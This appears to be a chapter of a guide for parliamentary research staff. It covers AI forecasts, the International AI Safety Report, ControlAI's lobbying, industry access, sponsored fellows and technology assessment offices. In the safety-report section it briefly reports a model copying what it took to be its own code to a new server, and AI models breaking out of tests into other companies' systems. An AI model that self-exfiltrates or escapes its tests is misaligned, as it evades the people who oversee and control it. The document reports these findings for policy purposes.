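Lord Fairfax went further than the briefing, as members are free to do. He called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. He also feared that there might be "a window of only, say, five years" in which to protect people from it, according to Westminster Brief. The five-year figure did not come from the Library, and members will get dates from someone else if their briefing contains none.

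### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit started the International AI Safety Report to give themselves a common account of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the more than 100 experts who contributed to the February 2026 edition. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a parliament's staff can draw on it without adopting anyone's legislative proposals.

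Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly than the Library did, covering only active cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They then report the evidence on each ability a system would need, so a reader learns both what has happened and how far it is from a disaster. On survival, for example, a model in one laboratory study copied what it took to be its own code to a new server when it had the chance. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers in the real world.

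Most of their sections end by describing what researchers don't know and why the subject is hard for policymakers. They give no probability for loss of control, but describe it as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

One of their few numbers shows how a figure can gain authority as people repeat it. They report that AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. They call the survey a pilot but don't give its size. METR (2025), which ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters. With so few experts, leaving one out could have noticeably changed the median. Staff who quote the 20% figure should also say that it comes from eight people.

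Bengio and colleagues handle dissent better than the Library does. They state both positions on loss of control and give reasons for each. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will stop them. They name these experts only in the references. The contributors themselves disagree. Narayanan was a senior adviser, and the writers included Sayash Kapoor, who shares his view of AI as a "normal technology", and Tom Davidson, whose model of runaway progress the AI Futures Project used in November. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The published list includes China but not the United States, although many of the contributors work at American universities.

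The report's main weakness is that parts of it are out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and that this length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach three-hour tasks in about 18 months. METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May 2026, five months after the cutoff for the report's evidence. The statement that long autonomous operation "is not yet feasible" is also dated. So is the reassurance that models show dangerous behaviour mainly in laboratories, because in the summer AI models broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. The list of mechanisms is still a good starting point, but any statement about "current systems" needs checking.

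### Scenarios and horizon scanning

When forecasts differ by decades, a legislature can ask how its law would work under each one instead of asking which is right. A *scenario* is a coherent story about one possible future, usually without a probability. The OECD wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030, all of which it calls plausible, and Bengio and colleagues reprint them. The last column of the table applies them to the member's amendment.

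| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it would mean for the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Hours of human work quickly, but unreliably and with much supervision | The same tests would stay useful for years |
| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant, including on the web | Officials would need to revise the tests now and then |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks that take a person a month | Testers would have to watch long, independent work, which is slow and expensive |
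| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level | A company might use its riskiest model internally for months, so a duty tied to release could come too late |

The fourth row suggests extending the amendment to cover internal use. Members can debate whether that is worth the trouble without first agreeing on how likely the fourth scenario is.

The historical parallel for the stall scenario is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The parallel for the acceleration scenario is DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020. These examples help members see that either could happen, but they don't show which one AI resembles. The stall scenario is also out of date, because the OECD assumed that gains would stop after 2025 and they didn't. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD assumed.

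Good scenarios take time to develop. CFG, a Brussels think tank, worked on its set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. The team began by listing 25 factors that might shape the technology, and had to keep revising the scenarios as the facts changed. A research service with only a week should use an existing set and spend the week on the last column.

*Horizon scanning*, a regular search for early signs of change before anyone knows which of them matter, comes earlier in the process. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, whose members study long-term questions and rarely handle bills. In 2018 it published a study by Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi of 100 technologies that might transform society by 2037, several of them forms of AI. They scored each technology by its likely effect on 20 areas of life. Because the committee had published a similar list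 in 2013, they could also check how that list had fared. This check is the clearest result of the exercise, and it is much harder to trace a particular law to the committee's scanning.

Estonia's Foresight Centre, a small research unit attached to the parliament, works more with scenarios. One set, which runs to 2035, concerns a "surveillance society" in which governments and companies use AI to analyse ever more personal data. Members can use such scenarios to discuss the limits of state surveillance before a minister introduces a bill. As in Finland, it is hard to show that this work has changed any votes.

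### Does a briefing make speculation respectable?

Some critics would prefer that research services not cover the distant future. A guess looks like a finding when it is published under a parliament's crest, and a range like "35–65%" looks like a measurement even though it is the spread of a few people's opinions. The subject can also take attention away from others. Smith (2026) complains in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears centers on an intelligence explosion, and he doubts that this is the right discussion to have.

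The usual reply is that members will hear the speculation anyway, from campaigners who brief them on extinction and from companies that promise cures for disease. If the research service doesn't cover it, they will hear it without the doubts about it. The head of MI5 warned against hype and still thought it "reckless" to ignore the possible harm. Even Narayanan limits his "normal technology" view to the period before any break in the trend, such as AI that improves itself. A legislature that accepts his view would still want to know what such a break would look like.

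This answers the argument for leaving out long-term consequences, but an official crest on the briefing may still make forecasts look like established facts. Staff can reduce that risk by naming the source in the same sentence as each forecast, keeping forecasts out of tables of facts, and sending the draft to both a sceptic and a believer. They can also keep the long-term part short when the decision doesn't depend on it, as with a bill on labelling AI images.

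Others make the opposite complaint, that a legislature will act too late if it waits for experts to agree. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) has a section on opportunities that close early. A testing duty also takes time to set up, because it needs a bill, a regulator, staff and technical standards, and the EU spent years on its own. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a legislature that starts after the experts agree will not finish in time.

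Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and also describe its other side, that a legislature that acts early may entrench rules that don't work. If the EU had passed the first draft of its AI Act unchanged, the law would have focused on particular uses of AI, with no rules for general-purpose models. Early rules are also hard to remove once companies and officials have adapted their routines to them.

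The two complaints conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. A legislature can require incident reports, pay for testers and set a review date on fairly weak evidence, since these steps do little harm if the warnings prove wrong and produce better evidence in the meantime. A ban on training certain models would do far more harm if the warnings were wrong, so members may reasonably want stronger evidence first. Those who think the danger is a year away will answer that the stronger evidence may arrive too late. Staff can't settle that disagreement in a briefing, because it depends on which mistake members would rather risk, but they can explain the consequences of each.

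## Judging advice from advocates, companies and sponsored fellows

Research staff mostly wait for a member to ask them something, but outside advisers approach the office themselves. They email to request a meeting, offer to help with a speech, draft an amendment, or encourage constituents to write in. Some organisations pay for a specialist to spend a year in a legislator's office. Much of this help is good, and an office with two to five staff can't easily refuse it. But most people who offer it also want something, and staff should find out what it is before the member repeats their claims.

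ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has published enough about its methods that outsiders can follow its UK campaign from the first emails to a bill.

### A briefing, then a request

ControlAI started briefing UK politicians in September 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. At an introductory briefing, two of its staff usually explain why they think superintelligence could wipe out humanity and then ask the politician to support a public statement. García Martínez describes the first 140 of these briefings, up to February 2026, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Politicians attended 126 of them, and ControlAI met only their staff at the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

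Signatories to the statement note that leading scientists and AI company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They agree that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". They call on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

ControlAI got politicians to sign a text containing the word "extinction", though several MPs and staffers had warned that nobody would. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Once 40 or 50 politicians had signed, supporters began to introduce their colleagues. García Martínez learned to suggest a next step early in meetings after one politician complained of being able to "go home very aware and still not know what to do".

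ControlAI also gets the public to write to lawmakers. By January 2026, people in the US and UK had used its online tools to send them more than 160,000 messages, according to a post by its founder, Andrea (2026). About 30,000 people sent these messages, an average of more than five each. An office that receives many similar emails should therefore count the senders and check how many live in the constituency.

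### From a statement to a ban

The statement calls for regulation and doesn't mention a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez explains that ControlAI moved on to the case for a ban as politicians came to understand the issue. This is an ordinary way to campaign, but it makes it easy to misdescribe what people signed. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords on 29 January 2026 that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and that its proposals included a ban. A listener could easily have concluded that all of them wanted a ban.

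This was the second Lords debate on superintelligence that month. Lord Fairfax, who opened the first, thanked ControlAI for help in preparing his speech and described it as "a company working in this area", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. ControlAI is legally a company, but the description leaves out that it is a campaign group. Lord Hunt, who opened the second debate, also thanked ControlAI for its support. Although ControlAI had helped start the second debate, only five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister that day supported a moratorium or a ban. The other five thought it unenforceable, unrealistic for now or unwise.

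In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict work that could lead to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a global ban.

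Members should read the bill's definition of superintelligence before they support the bill, because it differs from the usual meaning. The bill would cover systems that can seriously damage the UK's security because they can displace or get round human authorities. A hacking agent that is worse than a person at most tasks might meet that test. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the definition in the March amendment also depends on threats to international stability.

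More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September, asking him to support the bill and to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement. Some of them may have been unwilling to support a ban, or may not have seen the letter in time.

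The UK government refused to back the bill but said it was looking at narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. A similar US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is also unlikely to pass (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

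The subject has still stayed on the agenda. According to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, the Plaid Cymru MP was due to lead the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber on 19 November. On 30 November, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and to chair a new Cabinet committee on it (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). This is close to the letter's second request, but the announcement doesn't mention the campaign, and nobody outside government can tell how much the campaign helped.

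Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which agreed its report the day after Sobel introduced the bill. The report makes a similar call for a prohibition. Sir Desmond Swayne, who questioned witnesses during the inquiry, had also signed ControlAI's statement. A legislator abroad who cited the bill and the report as independent signs of concern would therefore be counting some of the same people twice. This overlap doesn't show that ControlAI shaped the report, since the committee had eleven other members and took evidence for months.

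### What 125 signatures are worth

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, 32 of them in the devolved legislatures. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. They concluded that it is among the fastest such campaigns in recent British politics.

| Campaign | Names collected | Time | What people agreed to |
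|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 politicians | 16 months | A statement on regulating powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 246 politicians | About 5.5 years | Support for a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | A referendum on the EU |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |
| Conservative Environment Network | 80, down from over 130 | 15 years | Broad environmental principles |
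| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 politicians | About 3 years | Open letters against net zero policies |
| Results UK | More than 375 politicians | 40 years | Membership of all-party groups |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | An online pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | A pledge on how to vote |

The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism, but they also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

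Their figures look less impressive for MPs alone. ControlAI's 125 signatures work out at about 94 a year, twice Zero Hour's rate, but only about 46 of the signatories were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour's 192 MPs also come to about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge and the Big Ask were both much faster. The figure of 94 a year also counts from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September lowers ControlAI's overall rate to about 75 a year.

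In ControlAI's favour, all eight of the other campaigns were fairly successful, and most started with a subject that politicians already knew. ControlAI also had about three people doing its parliamentary work, while Friends of the Earth had an estimated 10 to 20 on the Big Ask. But the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act, and ControlAI hasn't changed any law so far.

ControlAI's reported sign-up rate of about 48.5% covers only politicians who had a meeting and had not already supported the campaign. It excludes those who ignored ControlAI's emails and those who signed by email or before the meeting began. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who don't, so a group that briefed every MP shouldn't expect half of them to sign.

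The briefings also cannot account for all the signatures. Even if each of the more than 160 reported meetings had been a first meeting with one unconvinced politician, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures, leaving nearly 50 to explain. Emails from constituents brought in only an estimated five to ten. Many of the remaining signatories may have signed because colleagues had.

A signature shows that a politician was willing to support the statement in public, which takes some courage when it contains the word "extinction", but not what the politician understood. Anyone can accept that scientists have warned about extinction without agreeing with them, and a Labour MP might sign mainly to hold the government to its promise to regulate. ControlAI has not published a test of what politicians knew before and after a briefing, although researchers have run experiments on other briefings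 for legislators.

### How much access companies get

The same assessment counts AI companies' meetings with UK ministers, using official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025. It reports 530 ministerial meetings about AI across government, 314 of them at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's meetings included 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everybody outside industry had 28 in total. ControlAI had none at the department and about one elsewhere.

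Ministers publish lists of their outside meetings, but MPs don't have to, so nobody knows how often companies brief MPs. ControlAI's briefings are public knowledge mainly because ControlAI writes about them. The figures therefore don't show that companies have hundreds of times as much access to Parliament as ControlAI. Ministers also have reasons to meet companies that ordinary MPs don't, such as buying software or attracting a data centre, and a meeting about a data centre counts the same as one about safety law. Those who made the comparison say that it isn't like for like and that such meetings don't prove undue influence.

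The ratio is still a reason for the department to look at whom it invites. It may understate companies' access, because the records leave out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers. Britain's register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a company's own policy team doesn't appear in it.

US disclosure rules also cover lobbyists on a company's own staff. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Amazon had 126 of them, and presumably many of those worked on subjects other than AI. Fortune counted 307 in early 2026, but for a different set of companies, so the two totals don't show whether lobbying grew. García Martínez also reports that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million for two political funds to influence the 2026 midterm elections. Over about nine months,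 ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff meeting members of Congress and their aides.

Companies answer that legislators need them because they know things nobody else does. The UK government at least partly agrees. In the January debate, a minister said that working closely with the companies had allowed the AI Security Institute to test more than 30 models. Burnham phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the November announcement to ask what they were seeing in their own research. A legislator who refused to talk to companies would lose that information. Questioning them at a public hearing at least puts their answers on the record.

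Companies also say that they don't simply lobby against regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a passage that Baroness Cass read to the Lords that responsibility for AI "shouldn't be left only to companies" and that Anthropic argues for rules on transparency. Anthropic also supported California's SB 53. So not every company opposes all rules, but a company can sincerely support a rule that also suits it, such as a reporting duty that it already meets and a smaller competitor would struggle to afford.

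A company's employees may disagree with its lobbyists. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, according to Cappelletti. One, a Google DeepMind engineer, made clear that this was a personal view. Staff should always ask whether an adviser from a company speaks for the company.

### Specialists whom somebody else pays

Under a fellowship, an outside organisation pays a specialist to work in a legislator's office, usually for a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a fellowship programme in Congress for decades, and in 2023 it quickly recruited six people to work on AI.

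One of them was Kiri Wagstaff, who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and worked on machine learning for space missions. Wagstaff interviewed on 15 August, got an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August to work for Senator Mark Kelly. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) lists the duties as analysing AI bills, proposing new ones, meeting companies and constituents, and training the office's staff to use AI. The job also included work on space and aviation bills.

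Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI laws, and Kelly chose which to pursue. One became a bill to teach consumers what AI can and can't do, which Kelly and Republican Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2024. It didn't pass before that Congress ended, and supporters reintroduced it in May 2025 as part of a broader bill on AI education. An outside adviser could have suggested the same idea, but would have found it harder to spend months working on it with both parties.

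Wagstaff doesn't say in the slides who paid for the fellowships, although their funding had been publicly disputed. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was supporting AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared these fellows would draw attention to extinction and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that strict licensing would favour the largest developers. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for the AAAS group to which Wagstaff belonged.

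Both programmes replied that their funders did not choose the fellows or direct their work. This may well be true, but funders can still have influence by deciding which programme to support, and because fellows may hope to work for a sponsor later. The consumer bill, for example, would have placed its main duty on the Commerce Department and none on AI developers. A sceptic would notice that this suited the sponsors. But Kelly chose the idea, a senator from the other party supported it, and there is no evidence that any company asked for it.

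Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In January 2026, the UK government announced a group of AI fellows who would spend a year building tools for public services, funded by $1 million from Meta. These fellows work for ministers rather than Parliament, but their host department is also responsible for AI policy. Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI and, a minute later, congratulated the government on the scheme.

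Congressional offices still want fellows. Wagstaff reports 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. If Congress banned outside funding without paying for replacements, many offices would have nobody with technical training. Until Congress pays for fellows itself, an office can publish the names of a fellow's sponsors and keep the fellow off bills that would directly affect those sponsors.

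### Four checks

A staff member can check most outside advice in an afternoon.

| Question | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Ask for the largest funders and each one's share of income | "Donations", with no names |
| What do they want? | Get the request in writing before the meeting | The request grows after the member agrees |
| Where does the claim come from? | Read the original passage | The claim has become firmer with each retelling |
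| Who disagrees? | Ask an expert who rejects the claim and has no stake in the decision | The adviser can't name a serious critic |

Legislators would need to ask ControlAI who funds it. ControlAI's *About Us* gives its legal status but doesn't name a funder. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that can lobby freely and doesn't have to publish its donors' names. An entry with its contact details in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026) lists gifts as its main source of income. The research institute GovAI, by contrast, has named Open Philanthropy as the source of most of its funding and disclosed that the chair of its advisory board works at DeepMind. These disclosures make GovAI's possible biases easier to judge, though they don't make its research right or ControlAI's claims wrong.

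If an adviser asks a member to sign a statement, the member's office should keep a copy of the exact text. A member who signed ControlAI's statement can then correct a journalist who lists them as supporting a ban. If an adviser helped with a speech or an amendment, the member should say so, as Lord Fairfax did.

The Lords debates also show how claims change as people repeat them. Lord Fairfax said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. The figure comes from a 2023 podcast interview, in which Amodei was talking about the broader possibility of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, including through human misuse of AI. In the same debate, Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei as saying that "maybe" we understand 3% of how AI systems work. Three weeks later, Lord Clement-Jones left out the "maybe" when he told the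 Lords that Amodei "admits that we understand only 3%".

Baroness Ritchie handled a claim better by naming its source and seeking a second opinion. She told the Lords that, according to briefings from ControlAI, there was no technical solution in sight for keeping superintelligence under control, and asked the minister for the government's view. The minister mentioned £15 million for research on the problem but didn't say whether a solution was in sight, so Ritchie's staff would still have needed to ask a researcher.

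Before the second debate, Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. He told the Lords that experts disagreed widely about when superintelligence might arrive, named people on each side, and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He also suggested consulting on whether the law should force companies to open their models for testing. Few members know whom to call, but their staff can ask a university or the research service for the names of two experts.

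Claims from people who aren't lobbyists need the same scrutiny. Lord Markham argued in the second debate that superintelligence would take far fewer resources to build than nuclear weapons and would be much easier to hide. Lord Goldsmith had pointed out in the first debate that the most advanced AI depends on scarce chips in large data centres, which governments could monitor. A chip specialist could tell a member's staff in one phone call how far each argument holds today and what would have to change for a hidden project to become realistic.

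## Setting up a permanent technology assessment office

A legislature that doesn't want to depend on companies and campaign groups for technical advice can set up its own permanent office. Legislators have to decide who picks the subjects, how fast the office works, whether it makes recommendations and who does the research. The United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and France made different choices, and the US Congress closed its office after 23 years.

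### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, the congressional committees that oversaw research spending got much of their expert advice from the agencies that would spend the money. Representatives Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, and Charles Mosher, a Republican, spent years building support for an alternative, as Kate Kohn recounts in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give lawmakers early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology.

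A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set OTA's policies and appointed its director. A council of outside experts advised it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, last updated in 2020, says that only the board, a committee chair, or the director after consulting the board could start a study. A chair could pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member or from most of its members.

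OTA faced an early crisis despite the even split. Erica Goldman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, says board members had their own aides working inside OTA. By 1977, a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and Congress had cut the budget. Daddario, OTA's first director, resigned.

The board then gave up its role in hiring staff and choosing advisory panels. John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, made it a priority to stay out of party fights. OTA put experts and interest groups with opposing views on the same panel, and its reports set out options without recommending one. For a proposal like the member's amendment on testing frontier models, an OTA report might have compared compulsory tests, voluntary tests and legal liability for harm.

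Members who dislike one option can still use the analysis of the others. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that many members don't want to be told what to do, so the consensus recommendations of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, could not replace OTA's work. But choosing which options to list still involves value judgements, and Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center, a research institute, criticised OTA for hiding such judgements behind an appearance of objectivity.

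In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Gibbons had three outside analysts review the paper and, on their advice, refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the reviewers were already unsympathetic to missile defence, but praised OTA's independence and quality control in the same publication. Four years later, the Associated Press called OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline, while the Republican senator Jesse Helms called its work on the missile shield "pernicious and distorted". Many members of both parties had come to trust OTA, but some who would later vote on its budget had not.

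### Why Congress closed it

In 1995 OTA had a budget of about $22 million and around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It had produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and memoranda. Congress stopped funding OTA that year but never repealed the law that created it, so the office still legally exists.

Goldman thinks OTA closed because too few members used it. The rules on who could request a study and the wait for a full report, often 18 months or more, made this likely. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House science committee in 1995, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports too often came "well after the decisions had been made". Back in 1979, the Democratic senator Jim Sasser passed on complaints that most of the studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse.

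This evidence has gaps. Sasser spoke in the year Gibbons took over, so the complaints were mostly about OTA before Gibbons's reforms. Walker belonged to the majority that closed the office, so he had a reason to defend the decision. OTA also gave briefings and testimony during its studies, and members who used these wouldn't have had to wait for the final report.

Moran (2026) offers a rival, political explanation in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an opinion article in a left-leaning magazine. Moran blames OTA's closure on Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House after Republicans won both chambers in 1994, and says OTA was a success that infuriated conservatives because it gave members a source of information other than industry. Before the closure, *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reported that Republican leaders had indeed announced plans to abolish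 OTA as part of the wider aims of their election platform, the Contract With America.

The leaders said they wanted to save money and streamline government. They had promised to cut Congress's own staff, and a small agency was an easy place to start. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the budget bill in the House, said OTA had "done a good job" but that other agencies could do the same work. Some Republicans disagreed. Henry Hyde supported a plan to cut OTA's budget by about a third and move its analysts to the Congressional Research Service. The House adopted an amendment to transfer OTA's functions there, which required some Republican votes. A Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and Congress did not go through with it.

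The change of majority explains the timing of OTA's closure better than weak demand does, because OTA had already survived at least 16 years of complaints about lateness, bias and duplication. Weak demand may explain why its defenders couldn't save it, but the House vote suggests that OTA had more support than Goldman's account implies. Under either explanation, a new office would be safer if it had regular users in both parties who did not sit on its board.

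### What the Government Accountability Office does now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gradually took over some of OTA's work. It published its first technology assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. In 2019 it set up a separate science and technology team, which it expected to grow from 49 people to 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). That is more than the 143 employees Congress allowed OTA in its last decade, but GAO's team also audits federal science programmes.

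| What Congress gets | How long it takes | Output by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation, such as comments on a draft bill | As little as 24 hours | About 90 in 2024 |
| Two-page explainer | Three months | 53 since 2019 |
| Full technology assessment | Roughly 14 to 18 months | 32 since 2019 |

A full GAO assessment takes an estimated 14 to 18 months on average, if GAO keeps finishing six a year as it did in 2024. The range reflects an inconsistency in GAO's report, which gives different figures, from seven to nine, for the number of assessments under way in early 2025. GAO has started writing shorter assessments on some subjects, including generative AI, and these may be quicker. Its longest studies probably aren't much faster than OTA's were.

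In April 2026, GAO's acting head gave a Senate subcommittee a list of 44 finished and ongoing assessments (Brown, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Eight of the titles mention AI. Three of these assessments are on how companies develop and train generative AI, how they sell it, and how it affects people and the environment. The other five cover drug development, medical diagnosis, medical services, forecasting natural disasters, and cybersecurity. None of the titles mentions loss of control or frontier models, although the reports may still cover them.

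The team also publishes two-page explainers on AI, one of which warns that tools for detecting deepfakes work poorly in real conditions. GAO's training sessions on overseeing AI have reached more than 500 congressional staff, according to an article by GAO officials in The Hill. In May 2026, GAO released a framework for judging how competitive the United States is in AI, covering science, the workforce, governance and the economy (Edwards (2026), in *GAO Unveils Framework to Assess AI Competitiveness*).

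Like OTA, GAO offers options in its technology assessments. For example, its study of AI for forecasting natural disasters listed five, including ways to fill the data gaps that make forecasts less accurate in rural areas. GAO also starts many assessments itself when it thinks several committees will need them, so the study a committee wants may already be under way.

GAO's budget has been flat since fiscal 2024. Even with the increase it has requested for fiscal 2027, GAO would have about 10% fewer staff than at the end of 2024. These figures cover the whole agency, so the science team may have done better or worse.

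### The bill for a new office

On 29 October 2026, five members of the House introduced a bill, H.R. 10946, to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The lead sponsor, Mark Takano, a Democrat from California, said in a press release that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The other four are the Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and the Republican Jay Obernolte, who also helped draft the FRONTIER Act.

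The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It would also report on important trends in science and technology, and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year.

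Two weeks is much better than 18 months, but a legislator who has to vote in two weeks might not get the answer until the day of the vote. Experts on leave from their jobs would know the current technology, which changes too fast for a permanent employee to follow easily. But they would return to those jobs just as they had learned how Congress works. An engineer on leave from an AI company might also be reluctant to write something that hurts the company. The office could reduce that risk by applying the disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules that suit sponsored fellows.

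The bill doesn't specify funding. Supporters of earlier attempts most recently asked for $6 million, the same amount the House approved in 2019 before Congress dropped it from the final law. At the Congressional Research Service's average cost of about $230,000 per post, $6 million would pay for about 26 people. They could answer many short questions but would struggle to produce long studies as well.

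Congress had not passed the bill by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Earlier versions did not become law, including one from 2023 that the House sent to its administration committee (U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*). A 2019 version would have let any member request an assessment and required the office to publish its final reports, according to the American Institute of Physics' summary, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. Letting any member ask would fix one likely cause of OTA's weak demand, though 535 members could easily send more requests than 26 people can handle.

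### The case against a new office

Opponents in 1995 said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work, and that argument is stronger now that GAO has a science team. Supporters of the bill respond in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes, while the Congressional Research Service must provide quick information on every subject. The new office would offer both fast answers and deeper studies of technology. But GAO's science team already does both, so the supporters' description fits GAO's auditors better. The new office would differ from GAO more in its governance, because a board drawn equally from the two parties would oversee its work.

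Another objection is that Congress already gets more advice than it can use. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Harvard's Belfer Center concluded the same year that the main problem was the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. If nobody on a committee has time to read a report on AI testing, a second office that writes such reports won't help much.

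The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the research service, and adding a congressional science adviser who would help committees recruit specialists and watch for new technologies. It also found that congressional staff wanted a "standing roster of experts" they could call (AIP). In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published a draft bill for such an adviser's office, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). Specialists on a committee's own staff could help members use GAO's existing reports, but they would work for the committee's leaders and might find it harder to give advice that both parties trust.

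Some conservatives also doubt that OTA's model suits Congress today and worry about its political baggage, according to the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*. The institute, which favours free markets, nevertheless called for OTA's revival in 2018. The new bill's Republican sponsor may reassure some doubters, but one sponsor is weak evidence of wide support.

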